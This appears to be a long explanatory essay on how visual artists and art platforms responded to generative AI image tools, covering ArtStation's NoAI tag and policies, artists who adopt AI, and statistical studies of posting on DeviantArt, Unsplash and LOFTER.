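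The protesters wanted to keep using ArtStation. Jon Neimeister, who led 2D art on the game *SMITE*, argued that art directors would go elsewhere if generated images flooded the site. He objected to AI images "without a proper tagging and filtering system". Jessie Lam, a concept and storyboard artist, thought labels were too weak and wanted a complete ban. Both comments appear in 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images*.

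Epic Games, the company behind *Fortnite* and ArtStation's owner at the time, replied that the site's rules did not prohibit AI tools, and moderators removed many of the protest images. ArtStation later confirmed that it was hiding posts that broke its terms of service. It was unclear which terms they had broken, according to Carter (2022) in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform*, though the site did have a rule against spam and bulk messages. Some members posted new protest pictures with the line "Round Two, You're Not Listening". Others deleted their accounts, as Stanton noted in *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*.

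By December 16 ArtStation had introduced its own NoAI tag. Artists could apply it to single projects or, through an account setting, to everything they had posted. The tag added the "NoAI" line to the page's code, and ArtStation changed its terms of service to prohibit companies from training image generators on tagged work. This meant artists might be able to object under the site's terms even if courts decided that copyright law allowed the training.

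ArtStation's NoAI tag was off unless the artist turned it on. *NoAI Tagging on Projects* explained that an artist who did nothing was "neither allowing nor disallowing" the use of the work, which left the question to copyright law. Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, argued that blocking AI by default would also prohibit uses that the law might permit as fair use.

Nanitchkov, the illustrator who designed the protest logo, wanted the tag on by default, according to PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs*. The demand was reasonable, because Epic's policy also set a default for people who never opened their settings. DeviantArt had faced the same objection a month earlier and responded by adding its tags to all uploaded images.

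In February 2023, ArtStation let visitors hide work made with AI. The filter relied on uploaders to label their images "CreatedWithAI" or list the AI software they had used, so it could not hide generated images that people presented as their own paintings.

### The new owner's changes in 2026

In August 2026, Epic sold ArtStation to KitBash, which sells 3D assets to artists. Less than a month later, the new management turned on the NoAI tag for every new project and applied it to existing ones. It also began working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers while still letting search engines index portfolios. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that ArtStation acknowledged it could not fully prevent scraping of public pictures.

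The 2022 protesters waited three years and nine months for the default they wanted. Epic kept its policy despite the protest, and KitBash reversed it within weeks of replacing Epic as ArtStation's owner. The change of owner probably mattered more than the protest alone. But ArtStation said in its announcement that the community's message "has been clear", and the members who kept complaining had shown KitBash how to win back their trust.

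Plunkett found that professional artists' reactions ranged between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". Scrapers had had years to copy the site's pictures.

ArtStation still did not ban AI images. Foley said the company did not want to answer whether it should, since some artists saw a ban as the easier solution. The company did admit that its labels and filters had failed to keep generated images from overwhelming the pages where visitors discover new work, and it promised better controls.

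ArtStation introduced a new AI art policy on November 9, 2026. It now asks everyone who uploads a picture to declare it as mainly AI-generated, mixed, or made without generative AI. The site hides declared AI images from visitors by default, and members can report pictures they suspect. Visitors can choose how many reports it takes to hide a picture, and on the "Strict" setting a few are enough. Artists had mixed reactions to the changes, according to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?*.

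Hiding declared AI images gives uploaders a reason to lie, since they now lose most of their viewers if they tell the truth. Reports from members may catch some of those who lie. But the fan artists in Taylor and colleagues' study had seen people accuse human artists of using AI because of a badly drawn hand, and on ArtStation a few such accusations could get an honest painter's work hidden from potential employers.

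### Platforms that ban, label or separate AI images

Other platforms have chosen different rules for showing AI images.

| Platform | Rule for AI images | What visitors see |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | Banned | No AI images, if detection works |
| Getty Images | Banned since 2022 | No AI images, if detection works |
| Pixiv | Allowed with a label | AI images in separate rankings, with an option to hide them |
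| ArtStation | Allowed with a declaration | Declared AI images hidden by default |
| DriveThru marketplaces | Allowed in most sections | AI images shown, with an option to hide them |

A ban is the easiest rule for a client to understand, and Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese art platform, also chose one. But a site with a ban must decide how much AI use to allow. Storytellers Vault, a DriveThru section that bans AI-generated content, accepts Photoshop's built-in AI features unless the artist used them to generate part of the image, according to DriveThruComics' *Managing AI-Generated Content and DriveThru Policy*. Sites with bans also have to detect violations, and Cara's detector has mislabelled at least one human-made painting.

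Labels let a site treat a hand-painted character on a generated background differently from a fully generated image. Artists who use AI for part of a picture can stay on the site, and clients can decide whether that use matters to them. Separate rankings, like Pixiv's, also prevent someone who uploads fifty generated images a day from pushing painters off the main charts. Both labels and rankings depend on uploaders being honest about their AI use, and people who pass off AI images as handmade are the least likely to disclose it.

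A site's rules on displaying AI images don't determine whether its members' pictures are used for training. Cara banned AI images but was still easy to scrape. 404 Media reported that Patreon, where artists sell subscriptions, works with Cloudflare to block known training crawlers across the whole site while admitting search engines. Shutterstock accepted AI in 2022 and planned a fund to pay contributors whose work went into training. Such a fund could satisfy artists who want to be paid, but not those who want to be able to refuse.

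Artists who stay have more influence where organisers depend on them. Comic-Con's art show used to allow AI-generated work but prohibit its sale. After artists objected, it banned such work completely. An artist who contacted the show's organiser, Glen Wooten, said Wooten seemed opposed to generative AI but could not change the policy until artists "voiced their opinions loudly", 404 Media reported.

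Tougher rules on AI images do not always keep artists on a site. In October 2026 Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, began a crackdown, which Creative Bloq supported in *Etsy's crackdown on AI slop is welcome*. By mid-November artists were posting farewell messages over the company's new AI policy, according to *Artists and creators are leaving Etsy in droves* (Foley, 2026).

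## The case for working with generative tools

Many artists who adopt image generators begin by using them for the tedious parts of their work, which artists who refuse the tools still do by hand. These artists may object to how developers gathered the training data as strongly as those who refuse the tools, and still use a model to paint a background.

### What adopters hope to gain

The most obvious gain is time. One of the Chinese digital painters whom Meng and colleagues interviewed said in 2024 that AI could finish in a minute what took ten days to draw.

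Some artists also want to try more ideas. For *Understanding Visual Artists' Values and Attitudes towards Collaboration, Technology, and AI* (2024), Johnston and Thue surveyed 89 practising artists and interviewed 30 of them. One wanted to make ten versions of every spread and choose the best, but couldn't because of carpal tunnel trouble and a lack of time.

The survey asked what technological help the artists would accept. Forty-five per cent chose image enhancements such as lighting adjustments, 40 per cent chose early sketches, and 40 per cent chose help with ideas. Only 19 per cent chose finished images, and none of the interviewees said they wanted a system to make a whole artwork for them. Johnston and Thue concluded that the popular generators of the time, which focused on polished final pictures, did not meet artists' needs. Many of these artists had little experience with AI, so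 their answers are better evidence of what appealed to them than of what they did.

Other artists use AI for effects they could not easily produce alone. David Salle, a New York painter who has exhibited since the early 1980s, uses a model to take apart and reassemble his old compositions. He calls it "a compositional sledgehammer" in Right Click Save's *Working with a custom AI model sharpens the artist’s critical take* (2026).

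*Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) argues more generally that the need for technical skill in drawing, lighting and editing has limited creative work for a century, and that taste and intention will matter more as machines make that skill widely available. Woodbridge runs a studio of about fifty people in north-west England that uses all the main AI platforms. The argument will appeal to a director with more ideas than drawing ability, but it offers less to an illustrator who enjoys drawing and earns a living by doing it well.

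### How much of the picture the model makes

An artist who uses AI only for reference might include none of the model's output in the finished picture. One Chinese painter saved AI-generated comic characters on her phone because she liked their colour schemes. Artists have long collected references from Google Images and Pinterest, and several of Johnston and Thue's interviewees wanted a source they could control more closely.

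AI can also produce variants of a sketch or an idea. Another of the Chinese painters describes an idea to a generator, shows the client the rough sketch it produces, and starts drawing once they agree. The finished picture may contain none of the generated pixels, but if the client approved the generated layout, the model has strongly influenced the composition.

Artists also use models to fill or extend part of a picture, often the background. The artist marks an area, and the model generates new imagery only there, guided by the surrounding pixels and a prompt. One painter (P6) accepts AI backgrounds and sometimes a rough layout but draws every character's face herself, because "the face is where everything lives".

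P14, a hobbyist, uses a model to add base colours, the stage where she always got stuck. She sketches by hand, lets the model colour the sketch, corrects whatever looks wrong, and finishes the details herself.

Salle works in the opposite order. He prints the model's output on linen, then paints figures, cups and clothing over it in oil and acrylic. He can cover any part of the generated background he dislikes.

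Salle also chose what his model learned from. In 2023 he and an engineer, Grant Davis, began training a custom version of Stable Diffusion. According to The Art Newspaper (2025), they started with paintings by Edward Hopper for light and shadow, Giorgio de Chirico for deep perspective, and Arthur Dove for his use of black. The results were poor because the model could not render painted edges. Its edges began to look like brushstrokes only after Salle gave it dozens of his own quick, thick-brush sketches.

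Salle and Davis then trained the model on Salle's *Pastorals*, a series from 1999 and 2000. They control the output with a lever Davis built rather than with written prompts. The lever sets how closely the output resembles the training pictures, and they move it until they like the result. For the 2026 exhibition *My Frankenstein* they switched the training set to Salle's older *Tapestry* paintings, and the backgrounds became greyer and more compressed, with no horizon line. The process was the same, so the choice of training pictures had a large effect on how the new ones looked.

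In a fully generated series, the model makes every image, and the artist chooses the training data and settings and selects from the results. For the 2024 Whitney Biennial, the musicians and artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst made such a series by training a text-to-image model on pictures of Herndon in a costume that altered her body and exaggerated her red hair, according to the Whitney Museum's *xhairymutantx* (2024). Commercial generators already produced some of her features when users typed her name, and the artists wanted to change how such models depict "Holly Herndon".

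### A portrait of Sam Altman for *The New Yorker*

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* illustrated a profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a picture by the artist David Szauder. Altman stands in a blue sweater with a blank expression, surrounded by floating versions of his face, some angry and some wailing. Virginia (2026) called the picture "a jump scare" in *Your article about AI doesn’t need AI art*.

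The magazine supplied the subject, and Szauder had to find an image for it. According to AIChief's summary of Virginia's article, he sent about 15 sketches to Supriya Kalidas, a senior art director, and developed one into the final picture. The artist and the art director therefore settled on the idea of a man with many faces between them, as they would in any commission.

Szauder then decided where each head would go. He used Photoshop and AI editing tools that he did not name to generate and alter imagery within his arrangement. Finally, he corrected faces, lighting and clothing by hand, a stage AI Directory also describes.

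| Stage | Decided or done by people | Done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The magazine chose the subject | Nothing |
| Sketches | Szauder proposed about 15, and one went forward | Not disclosed |
| Composition | Szauder placed the heads | Nothing, by his account |
| Rendering | Szauder directed the edits | Generated and altered imagery |
| Corrections | Szauder fixed faces, lighting and clothing | Nothing, by his account |

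The magazine confirmed the number of sketches, but the rest of this account comes from Szauder. The AI tools presumably determined many small details of skin, hair and wool that a painter would have decided one by one. The credit line read "Generated using A.I.", which would also describe a picture made from a single prompt.

Virginia, an art director at The Verge, still thought the picture was a missed opportunity. She argued that it used the eeriness of AI imagery without showing viewers anything new about AI or the industry. Her criticism is about the idea behind the picture, which Szauder was responsible for whatever software he used.

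### Seventeen Chinese painters over five years

Meng and colleagues' research is unusual because it followed the same artists from before prompt-based generators were widely available. The first paper, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports yearly questionnaires and interviews. The second, *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), uses only the interviews.

The 2026 paper almost certainly has the same participants as the earlier one, which it cites, though it does not say so outright. Both list 17 painters with the same ages, genders, education and years of drawing, and many quotations appear in both. They are two reports on one study, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

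The team recruited the painters through Chinese social media in 2021. They were between 19 and 34 years old, and all had at least a year's experience and some awareness of generative AI. Eleven were professionals, mostly in game studios, publishing houses and design firms, and six were hobbyists. Every year they rated 12 statements on a scale of 0 to 10 and discussed the past year's work in an interview of about an hour.

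| Average score out of 10 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using generative AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI-generated works need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

In 2021 the painters were thinking of avatar makers, style-transfer apps and Photoshop filters. Only one reported using generative AI in creative work, and another called it a toy. When AI pictures spread across their social media feeds in 2022, the painters' curiosity turned to hostility. Words such as "ugly" and "trash" appeared 155 times in that year's interviews. One painter, P5, objected that a model "doesn't actually observe anything", whereas she based the forests she painted on places where she had stood.

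The hostile words had fallen to 34 by 2023 and had almost disappeared by 2024, partly because the pictures had improved and partly because colleagues and clients expected artists to use AI. Many of the painters used the tools for limited tasks and made the final decisions themselves. Several still disliked AI art even as they used the tools.

In 2025 the painters were slightly less enthusiastic and more concerned about which parts of the work they should keep doing themselves. P6 reserved faces for herself, and P14 settled on her four steps. Two painters planned to use AI only for early ideas. Six of the 14 remaining participants found the many polished AI pictures monotonous, and five reported lower pay, fewer openings or unemployment. P4, a design student, said "I just don't know where I fit" and could no longer identify a part of the work that needed him.

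The rise in the scores is too large to be explained by critics dropping out. The 15 painters who answered in 2022 averaged 1.20. If one of them had scored zero and then left, the other 14 would have averaged only about 1.3.

The first paper reports 13 participants in 2024 and 2025, while the second reports 14. The published averages fit 14, because whole-number scores from 13 people cannot average 7.57. The first paper also lists one painter as leaving after 2022 but quotes him from 2025. Several quotations are worded differently in the two papers, so it is safer to treat the quotations as loose translations than as exact words.

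The questionnaire results also do not fully match the interviews. In 2025, professionals rated the worry that AI would reduce demand or harm careers at only about 2.5 out of 10, though this average came from just five people. The copyright statement was about AI-generated works, so its high scores do not show how many painters opposed training on their own pictures. The study is good evidence that an artist can move from contempt for AI to regular use within two years, but its 17 volunteers came from one country's fast-moving commercial art industry, so it cannot show how many artists elsewhere have done the same.

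### Artists who use AI as a medium

The Chinese painters mostly used AI to make the kinds of pictures they already made. Some established artists instead build works that could not exist without a model and treat its training data as part of the art.

Los Angeles media artist Refik Anadol co-founded Dataland, a museum of AI art in the city, with Efsun Erkılıç. It opened in June 2026 with *Machine Dreams: Rainforest*, which surrounds visitors with changing images, sounds and scents. The exhibition runs on the Large Nature Model, built by Anadol's studio. In *Training AI to Understand Nature*, Anadol (2026) says the model combines more than 1.2 billion ecological data points from museums, research institutions and the studio's expeditions. In forests in Australia, Indonesia and California, his team recorded birds, insects and rain, and laser-scanned trees in three dimensions.

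A press release from Related Companies (2026), a property developer, refers to Dataland's "commitment to permission-based data practices". Anadol credits many of the laser scans to named scientists and sites, which makes their origins easier to trace than those of the photographs. Loughborough University's *DATALAND* puts the number of photographs at more than 135 million, from the Smithsonian, National Geographic and London's Natural History Museum. An institution may have the right to share a photograph for AI training without asking the photographer.

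Anadol's 2025 installation *Machine Dreams: Biophilia* combined the Large Nature Model with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, according to Google's *Powering the world’s first AI arts museum*. Permission for the nature data does not cover Gemini's training data.

Loughborough's catalogue more bluntly describes the ethical branding as commercial positioning for a ticketed attraction in a luxury retail complex. The ethical claim could still be true even if it helps sell tickets, but a full list of image sources would make it easier to believe.

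Herndon and Dryhurst have made training data the subject of their art. Their exhibition *Starmirror*, which opened in Berlin in October 2025, included *Arboretum*, a sculptural work about an image model called Public Diffusion. They trained the model entirely on public domain pictures, according to KW Institute for Contemporary Art's *Starmirror* (2025). The dataset contains 40 million images, with at least 600 examples of every motif in *Arboretum*, the number the artists consider necessary for the model to learn a general concept. Visitors could use an app to add pictures of things the dataset lacked.

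In the main hall, visitors and choirs sang in recorded sessions to create training data for a choral model. The consent rule, as Dryhurst described it in *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia* (Bauman, 2025), was that anyone uneasy about being recorded should not open their mouth. The sessions continued in Düsseldorf in 2026. Art Basel reported that for an earlier project, *The Call*, Herndon and Dryhurst tried out a data trust, an arrangement meant to share power between the singers and the people who use the resulting models.

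Salle, Anadol, and Herndon and Dryhurst all have resources that most illustrators lack, such as an engineer, a studio staff or a museum commission. A freelance illustrator could fine-tune a model on a few dozen drawings but could not alone assemble 40 million public-domain pictures.

### Adobe's four groups

Adobe sells Photoshop and the Firefly image generator, so it profits when artists adopt AI. Its report *How Creatives are thinking about AI*, published in June 2026, surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and sorted them into four groups by how they viewed and used AI.

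| Adobe's name for the group | Share of sample | Use AI daily | Feelings about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Champions | 25% | 47% | 85% excited |
| Pragmatic Middle | 41% | 25% | 27% excited, 51% mostly open |
| Enthusiastic Converts | 24% | 32% | 58% excited, 36% mostly open |
| Deliberate Skeptics | 10% | 4% | 50% skeptical, 39% against |

Adobe calls the Pragmatic Middle undecided about AI, but most of its members use it at least weekly, and 86 per cent say it has been good for their work. Even so, 92 per cent of the group believe developers should not train AI on artists' work without consent, close to the 97 per cent of Deliberate Skeptics who believe the same.

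Adobe writes of the middle group that "they are still reachable", which suggests that it sees them as potential customers. It also excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, which probably made the sample more favourable to the technology. The sample includes video makers and graphic designers as well as illustrators, who were less enthusiastic than average. In the American results, 42 per cent of illustrators were excited about AI, compared with 54 per cent of graphic designers.

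Adobe surveyed professionals about their use of AI for six tasks. Among those who do each task, 86 per cent used AI to research references and styles, 83 per cent to brainstorm, and 56 per cent when reviewing work with clients or collaborators. None of the six tasks was drawing or painting the picture, so the survey cannot show how many artists used AI to make the image.

### Does prompting count as making?

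The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in August 2024 that art results from making many choices. He estimates that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt takes about 100, so the program has to fill in the rest (quoted in Willison, 2024).

vrklovespaper, in *How to draw a cover*, applies a similar test to drawing: people can claim a picture as their own if they made the vast majority of its decisions. This does not exclude technology. The essay's example is Chon Kye-Young, a comic artist who draws by giving voice commands to a computer and never touches a pen. She passes the test because she still decides what goes on the page.

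Adopters often reply that they don't accept the first picture they get. In a note in CJR's *How to Make AI Art* (2023), an art director writes that it is easy to produce a picture of Jesus dunking a basketball, but not to produce the right one. Selection takes judgment, but ten yes-or-no choices are enough to narrow 1,000 pictures down to one, since each can halve the pile. If we count choices, as Chiang does, someone who generates 1,000 images and keeps the best has added little to the prompt.

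Artists add far more choices when they change what the model produces or control what it learns. Salle writes no prompt, selects the training pictures, and paints over the output himself. P14 draws the sketch and repaints the errors. Chiang's objection hardly applies to either of them, but it is a serious problem for someone who types a sentence and signs the result. Some adopters have the same concern about their own work. P6 said that if AI designed the face, she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing".

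Dryhurst replies that new media often look too mechanical at first. Early critics said photography only recorded what was in front of the camera and could not match the aura of painting. Photographers known as Pictorialists then developed lighting effects and other ways to express a personal view. A camera also fills in thousands of details that nobody chose individually, so counting choices would disqualify many photographs as art. But photographers choose a place, a moment and where to point the camera, and it took decades of such work to persuade the doubters. The comparison gives adopters a reason to expect good art from image generators, though it does not show that any particular generated picture is good.

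### Whose pictures the model learned from

The other main objection is that the tools were built using the work of artists who neither agreed to this nor were paid. An illustrator who uses a generator only for backgrounds still benefits from that work.

Dryhurst answers that people have always made culture by learning from existing work and reinterpreting it. Art students do copy paintings to learn, and later compete with the people who made them. But a student takes years to learn one or a few styles, whereas a company can sell millions of users a model that imitates thousands. Someone can therefore reasonably accept the student's copying and object to the company's.

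Artists can also choose a model with different training data, such as Adobe Firefly, which Johnston and Thue describe as trained only on licensed content. How much licensing helps depends on whether the fee reaches the artists whose work was used and whether they could have refused.

Artists who train a model on their own work usually still depend on other people's pictures. Salle's model is built on Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from such pictures. He and Davis relied on this, since they knew before they began that the model could recognise a tree or a mountain. In *Painting in the Present Tense*, his gallery, Thaddaeus Ropac, describes the model as trained "primarily" on his own work, which leaves out how much the base model had already learned. When any artist fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, their own pictures control the style, but the general ability to make a picture comes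 from the base model.

Public Diffusion avoids this problem because even its base training used only public-domain images. An artist could fine-tune it on personal drawings without relying on any living artist's unlicensed work. Its image collection has gaps, so Herndon and Dryhurst ask the public to add to it. But a client could still use such a model instead of hiring an illustrator, so training on public-domain images wouldn't help artists who object mainly to the competition.

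## Whether artists publish less when a platform takes up AI

When an art site adds an image generator or offers its members' pictures for AI training, the members have to decide whether to keep posting there. Researchers in three studies counted what artists posted before and after a site made such a change, rather than relying on what artists said in surveys. One study covered DeviantArt, another the photography site Unsplash, and the third the Chinese art sites LOFTER and Graffiti Kingdom.

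Each study relies on a natural experiment, an event that the researchers did not arrange and that affected some artists more, or earlier, than others. All report that artists posted less on the site that had taken up AI. The size of the fall is much less certain, because estimates vary a good deal with the statistical model.

### DreamUp and its training default

DeviantArt introduced its image generator, DreamUp, on November 11, 2022. The tool ran on Stability AI's technology and could make three pictures in a minute, for less than 10 cents a prompt. DeviantArt included every artwork on the site in DreamUp's training data unless members opted out.

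Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been public for months by then, but according to Lin, most DeviantArt members had not complained about image generators until they learned of this default. After two days DeviantArt reversed the default, excluding artworks unless their owners opted in. Members kept objecting, and in January 2023 a group of artists sued DeviantArt, Stability AI and Midjourney.

Lin followed the artists for fourteen months after the launch, so the original default was in place for only the first two days of the study's post-launch period. For the rest of that period, the study measures how artists responded to a site that still ran an image generator and had once signed them up for AI training without asking.

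### Digital painters compared with woodworkers

Lin selected artists whose work had appeared in DeviantArt's daily featured section before 2021 and who had stayed active since, and recorded their posts from January 2021 to December 2023. The main comparison covers 4,388 digital artists and 559 craft artists, none of whom had labelled any of their work as made with AI. The training default applied to both groups, but DreamUp could easily produce the kinds of images digital artists paint, such as dragons and sea monsters, and could not make physical objects such as carved wooden boxes.

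In about 70 per cent of the months, an artist posted nothing. This rules out working with simple percentage changes, since nobody can calculate a percentage change from zero. Lin used a Poisson regression, a model designed for counts, in which

expected posts = exp(a + m + β × D).

Here a is the artist's usual level of posting, m is whatever changed for everyone in that month, and D is 1 for digital artists from November 2022 onwards and 0 otherwise. Changing D from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected number of posts by e^β. The estimate of β was −0.24, which gives a multiplier of about 0.79, or a fall of about 21 per cent. Digital artists had averaged 1.43 posts a month before the launch, or about 17 a year, and a fall of that size takes the yearly figure to between 13 and 14.

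The usually quoted fall of 21 per cent is an imprecise estimate, with a standard error of 0.09 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to about 34 per cent. A few very productive members also strongly influence it. One digital artist, for example, posted 474 artworks in a single month. Lin tried capping the highest monthly counts, then leaving out the 1 per cent of artists whose posting had varied most, and repeated everything with an ordinary linear model.

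| Artists and counts used | Poisson model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| All artists, all counts | −21% | −12% (not significant) |
| Highest monthly counts capped | −14% | −10% (weakly significant) |
| Most variable 1% of artists left out | −19% | −17% |

All six estimates are negative, so the direction of the change is fairly certain. A fall of between 10 and 20 per cent is a safer summary than 21 per cent.

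Part of the gap also comes from the craft artists, whose total output rose slightly after the launch. Lin suggests they may have used DreamUp for ideas, or posted more to be noticed among all the AI images. Digital artists had the same reasons to post more, so Lin assumes their output would otherwise have risen too. If the rise was specific to craft artists, however, digital artists cut back by less than estimated.

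Lin's paper dates from August 2024. Lin presented the same estimates again in January 2025.

### Missing accounts and hidden AI users

Lin began collecting data about ten months after the launch, when some members, including some of the strongest objectors, had already deleted their DeviantArt accounts. The study probably understates the total effect because it omits these most complete withdrawals. Among accounts that still existed, digital artists were about two percentage points less likely than craft artists to remain active, but the difference was not statistically significant.

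Lin's method of identifying AI users adds further uncertainty. Lin counted artists as AI users once they had put a keyword such as "midjourney" or "aiart" on at least one post, so artists who used AI without saying so would have counted as non-users. To check for this, Lin looked for DeviantArt's "Created with AI" label, which the site attaches when a file's metadata shows that a generator made it. Only four of about 8,000 artists who had not disclosed AI use had work with this label.

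That check works only if people leave the metadata in their files. In a 2026 conference paper about a digital art platform, Du and Xue found that creators adapted to this kind of automatic labelling and that evasion increased after the platform introduced it. Any hidden AI users probably posted more after the launch, so counting them as non-users would make the fall in posting among real non-users look smaller than it was.

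The keyword method could also exaggerate the fall. Artists were counted as AI users only if they posted something, so nearly all the digital artists who gave up on DeviantArt in November 2022 stayed in the non-user group. Some of those who kept posting tried AI and moved out of that group, which left it with too high a share of people who had quit. Craft artists had less use for a generator, so fewer of them are likely to have moved. The published figures don't show whether this bias outweighs the effect of the missing accounts.

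### The same artists on Instagram

Lin also found 1,467 of these artists on Instagram, all with business or professional accounts. On DeviantArt, the digital artists in this smaller group posted 24 per cent less than expected from the craft artists' record, although the estimate was only weakly significant. On Instagram, the estimated fall was 6 per cent, which was not significantly different from zero.

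This is the most informative result in the study, because image generators were spreading everywhere in those months, not only on DeviantArt. Posting on Instagram should also have fallen if digital artists had become discouraged or had lost so many commissions that they drew less, and it should have risen if they had moved there from DeviantArt. Lin concludes that the artists kept making pictures but chose not to show some of them on DeviantArt.

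The Instagram estimate is too imprecise to show whether digital artists cut back only on DeviantArt. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 8 per cent, so they may have cut back a little everywhere and more on DeviantArt. Artists with business accounts also depend on Instagram to find customers, so they had more reason than hobbyists to keep posting there.

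Lin also used the Instagram accounts to test whether artists were holding back their best pictures. Lin matched each artist's posts on the two sites by title, description, date and tags, and a manual check of 150 artworks found that the matching was right 85 per cent of the time. Lin then used likes and comments on Instagram as a measure of quality. Pictures that artists posted to both sites received about 9 per cent more likes on Instagram than those they posted only to Instagram, so artists had been choosing their stronger work for DeviantArt. The gap did not change significantly after DreamUp arrived.

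More successful artists did not cut back more than others either. Lin divided the digital artists into three equal groups by how often people had downloaded their earlier work. Posting fell by 21 per cent in the top group, 27 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the bottom, but these differences were not significant. So students who learn from other people's paintings on DeviantArt had fewer new ones to study, though the standard was about the same.

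For digital artists who kept posting, views and downloads per artwork held steady relative to those of craft artists. The linear model shows 22 per cent fewer favourites and 13 per cent fewer comments, but Lin attributes this to a small number of very popular pictures, and the Poisson model shows almost no change.

### The DeviantArt artists who used AI

About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI. Lin compared 539 of these AI users, all digital artists established on the site before DreamUp launched, with the same craft artists. After the launch, the AI users posted 55 per cent more than the comparison would predict. When Lin matched them with craft artists of similar age, gender and country, the estimate was 60 per cent.

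These figures are weaker than the ones for non-users. In the linear model, the increase is 37 to 39 per cent, and neither estimate is significant. The AI users had averaged more than five posts a month before the launch, nearly four times as many as the digital artists who did not use AI, and matching on age, gender and country does not correct for that difference. The matched comparison also depends on only 99 craft artists. Artists had to post something to count as AI users, so the group contains hardly anyone who had given up on the site, which makes its average increase look larger.

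Taken at face value, the changes in the two groups roughly cancel out. In total, the 4,388 digital artists who did not use AI would have posted about 1,300 fewer pictures a month, and the 539 who did would have posted about 1,600 more. DeviantArt's established digital artists were thus adding about as many pictures as before, but a much larger share came from those who used AI for at least some of their work.

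The number of artists joining each month did not increase noticeably, but newcomers added far more pictures per person. Those who joined after the launch and used AI posted at rates few people could match by hand. Artists who joined in August 2023 averaged around 1,500 artworks a month in their first three months, or about 50 a day. Each of these pictures seems to have received fewer downloads than the work of earlier members.

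### Unsplash's 25,000 images

DeviantArt's members faced a new generator and a training default at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. Training came first on Unsplash, a free stock photography site with about 6 million images. In the summer of 2020, two years before Stable Diffusion, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI systems.

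In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, and four colleagues compared contributors whose images were in the dataset with those whose images were not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the Spanish business school where one of the researchers works.

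In the May 2025 revision of their paper, Peukert and colleagues estimate that the included contributors uploaded 37 to 38 per cent fewer new images than the comparison group, which Esade rounds to 40. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar tools made many more people aware of what developers could do with a collection of photographs.

The researchers also report that included contributors were slightly more likely to leave Unsplash. About 4.5 per cent of the included accounts had gone, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others, so the release drove away roughly seven additional contributors in every thousand. The photographs in the dataset were more likely than others to remain on the site. Their owners may have seen little point in deleting them, since any company that wanted the dataset could already have downloaded it.

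Professional photographers, and people with many images in the dataset, cut back more than casual contributors did. Photographers whose images were in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the site's paid service, which does not allow AI training on its images. Some of the pictures missing from the free site may have gone there instead, in which case the photographers would have withdrawn work from AI developers without leaving Unsplash.

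The drop in uploads also made the collection less varied. Esade reports that, over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by around 4 per cent and increased repetition by 2.5 per cent. These changes are modest, but the release contained only 25,000 images, less than half of one per cent of the site's collection. A release covering most contributors could have a larger effect.

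The estimate of 37 to 38 per cent has a serious weakness, because Peukert and colleagues found no significant drop in uploads when they applied a Poisson model to all the users in the study. Statisticians recommend this type of model for data in which many people post nothing in most months. It also produced the 21 per cent figure for DeviantArt, so a reader who accepts that figure has no obvious reason to ignore the Poisson result for Unsplash. The main estimate may still describe many contributors well, but it does not establish that Unsplash as a whole lost anything like 40 per cent of the images it would otherwise have received from this group.

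Many of the photographers also show their work on Instagram, where Peukert and colleagues found no significant change in how much they posted. As with DeviantArt, the artists did not seem to be posting less everywhere or moving the missing pictures to Instagram.

The team did not ask contributors why they uploaded less. Unsplash's photographers give their pictures away, so those who stop uploading usually lose exposure rather than sales. Artists who earn money through a site may find it harder to cut back as much. The study won the best paper award at the DRUID 2026 conference and was still a working paper that year.

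### LOFTER launches a generator and Graffiti Kingdom bans AI images

In early 2023, two Chinese art sites made opposite decisions about AI-generated images within two weeks. Graffiti Kingdom banned them on February 22, said it would review earlier uploads, and threatened to punish anyone who broke the rule. On March 6, LOFTER launched a "Profile Picture Generator" that made images from written prompts.

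LOFTER said the same day that it had trained the tool on open-source data and not on its members' work, but this did not calm them. On March 7 the company restricted the generator to profile pictures and removed the option to download or publish the results, and on March 8 it took the tool offline. It apologised on March 10 and again on March 16, and promised a "Creator Protection Plan" that would include a separate section for AI images. A year later there was no public sign that the section had opened.

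Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose of New York University compared the results of the two decisions in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, published in August 2026. Their data start in January 2020 for LOFTER and January 2019 for Graffiti Kingdom, and both sets end in December 2023. The main estimates cover 140,061 LOFTER members who post visual art and 24,178 Graffiti Kingdom members.

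Each decision affected everybody on the site at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group like DeviantArt's woodworkers. Instead, they compared artists at the same stage of membership. For example, one group had first posted on LOFTER 20 months before the launch, and another had first posted three to seven months earlier than that. The researchers compared what each group posted when its members had been on the site for 20 months. The earlier group reached that stage before the launch, so the generator cannot have influenced what they posted then.

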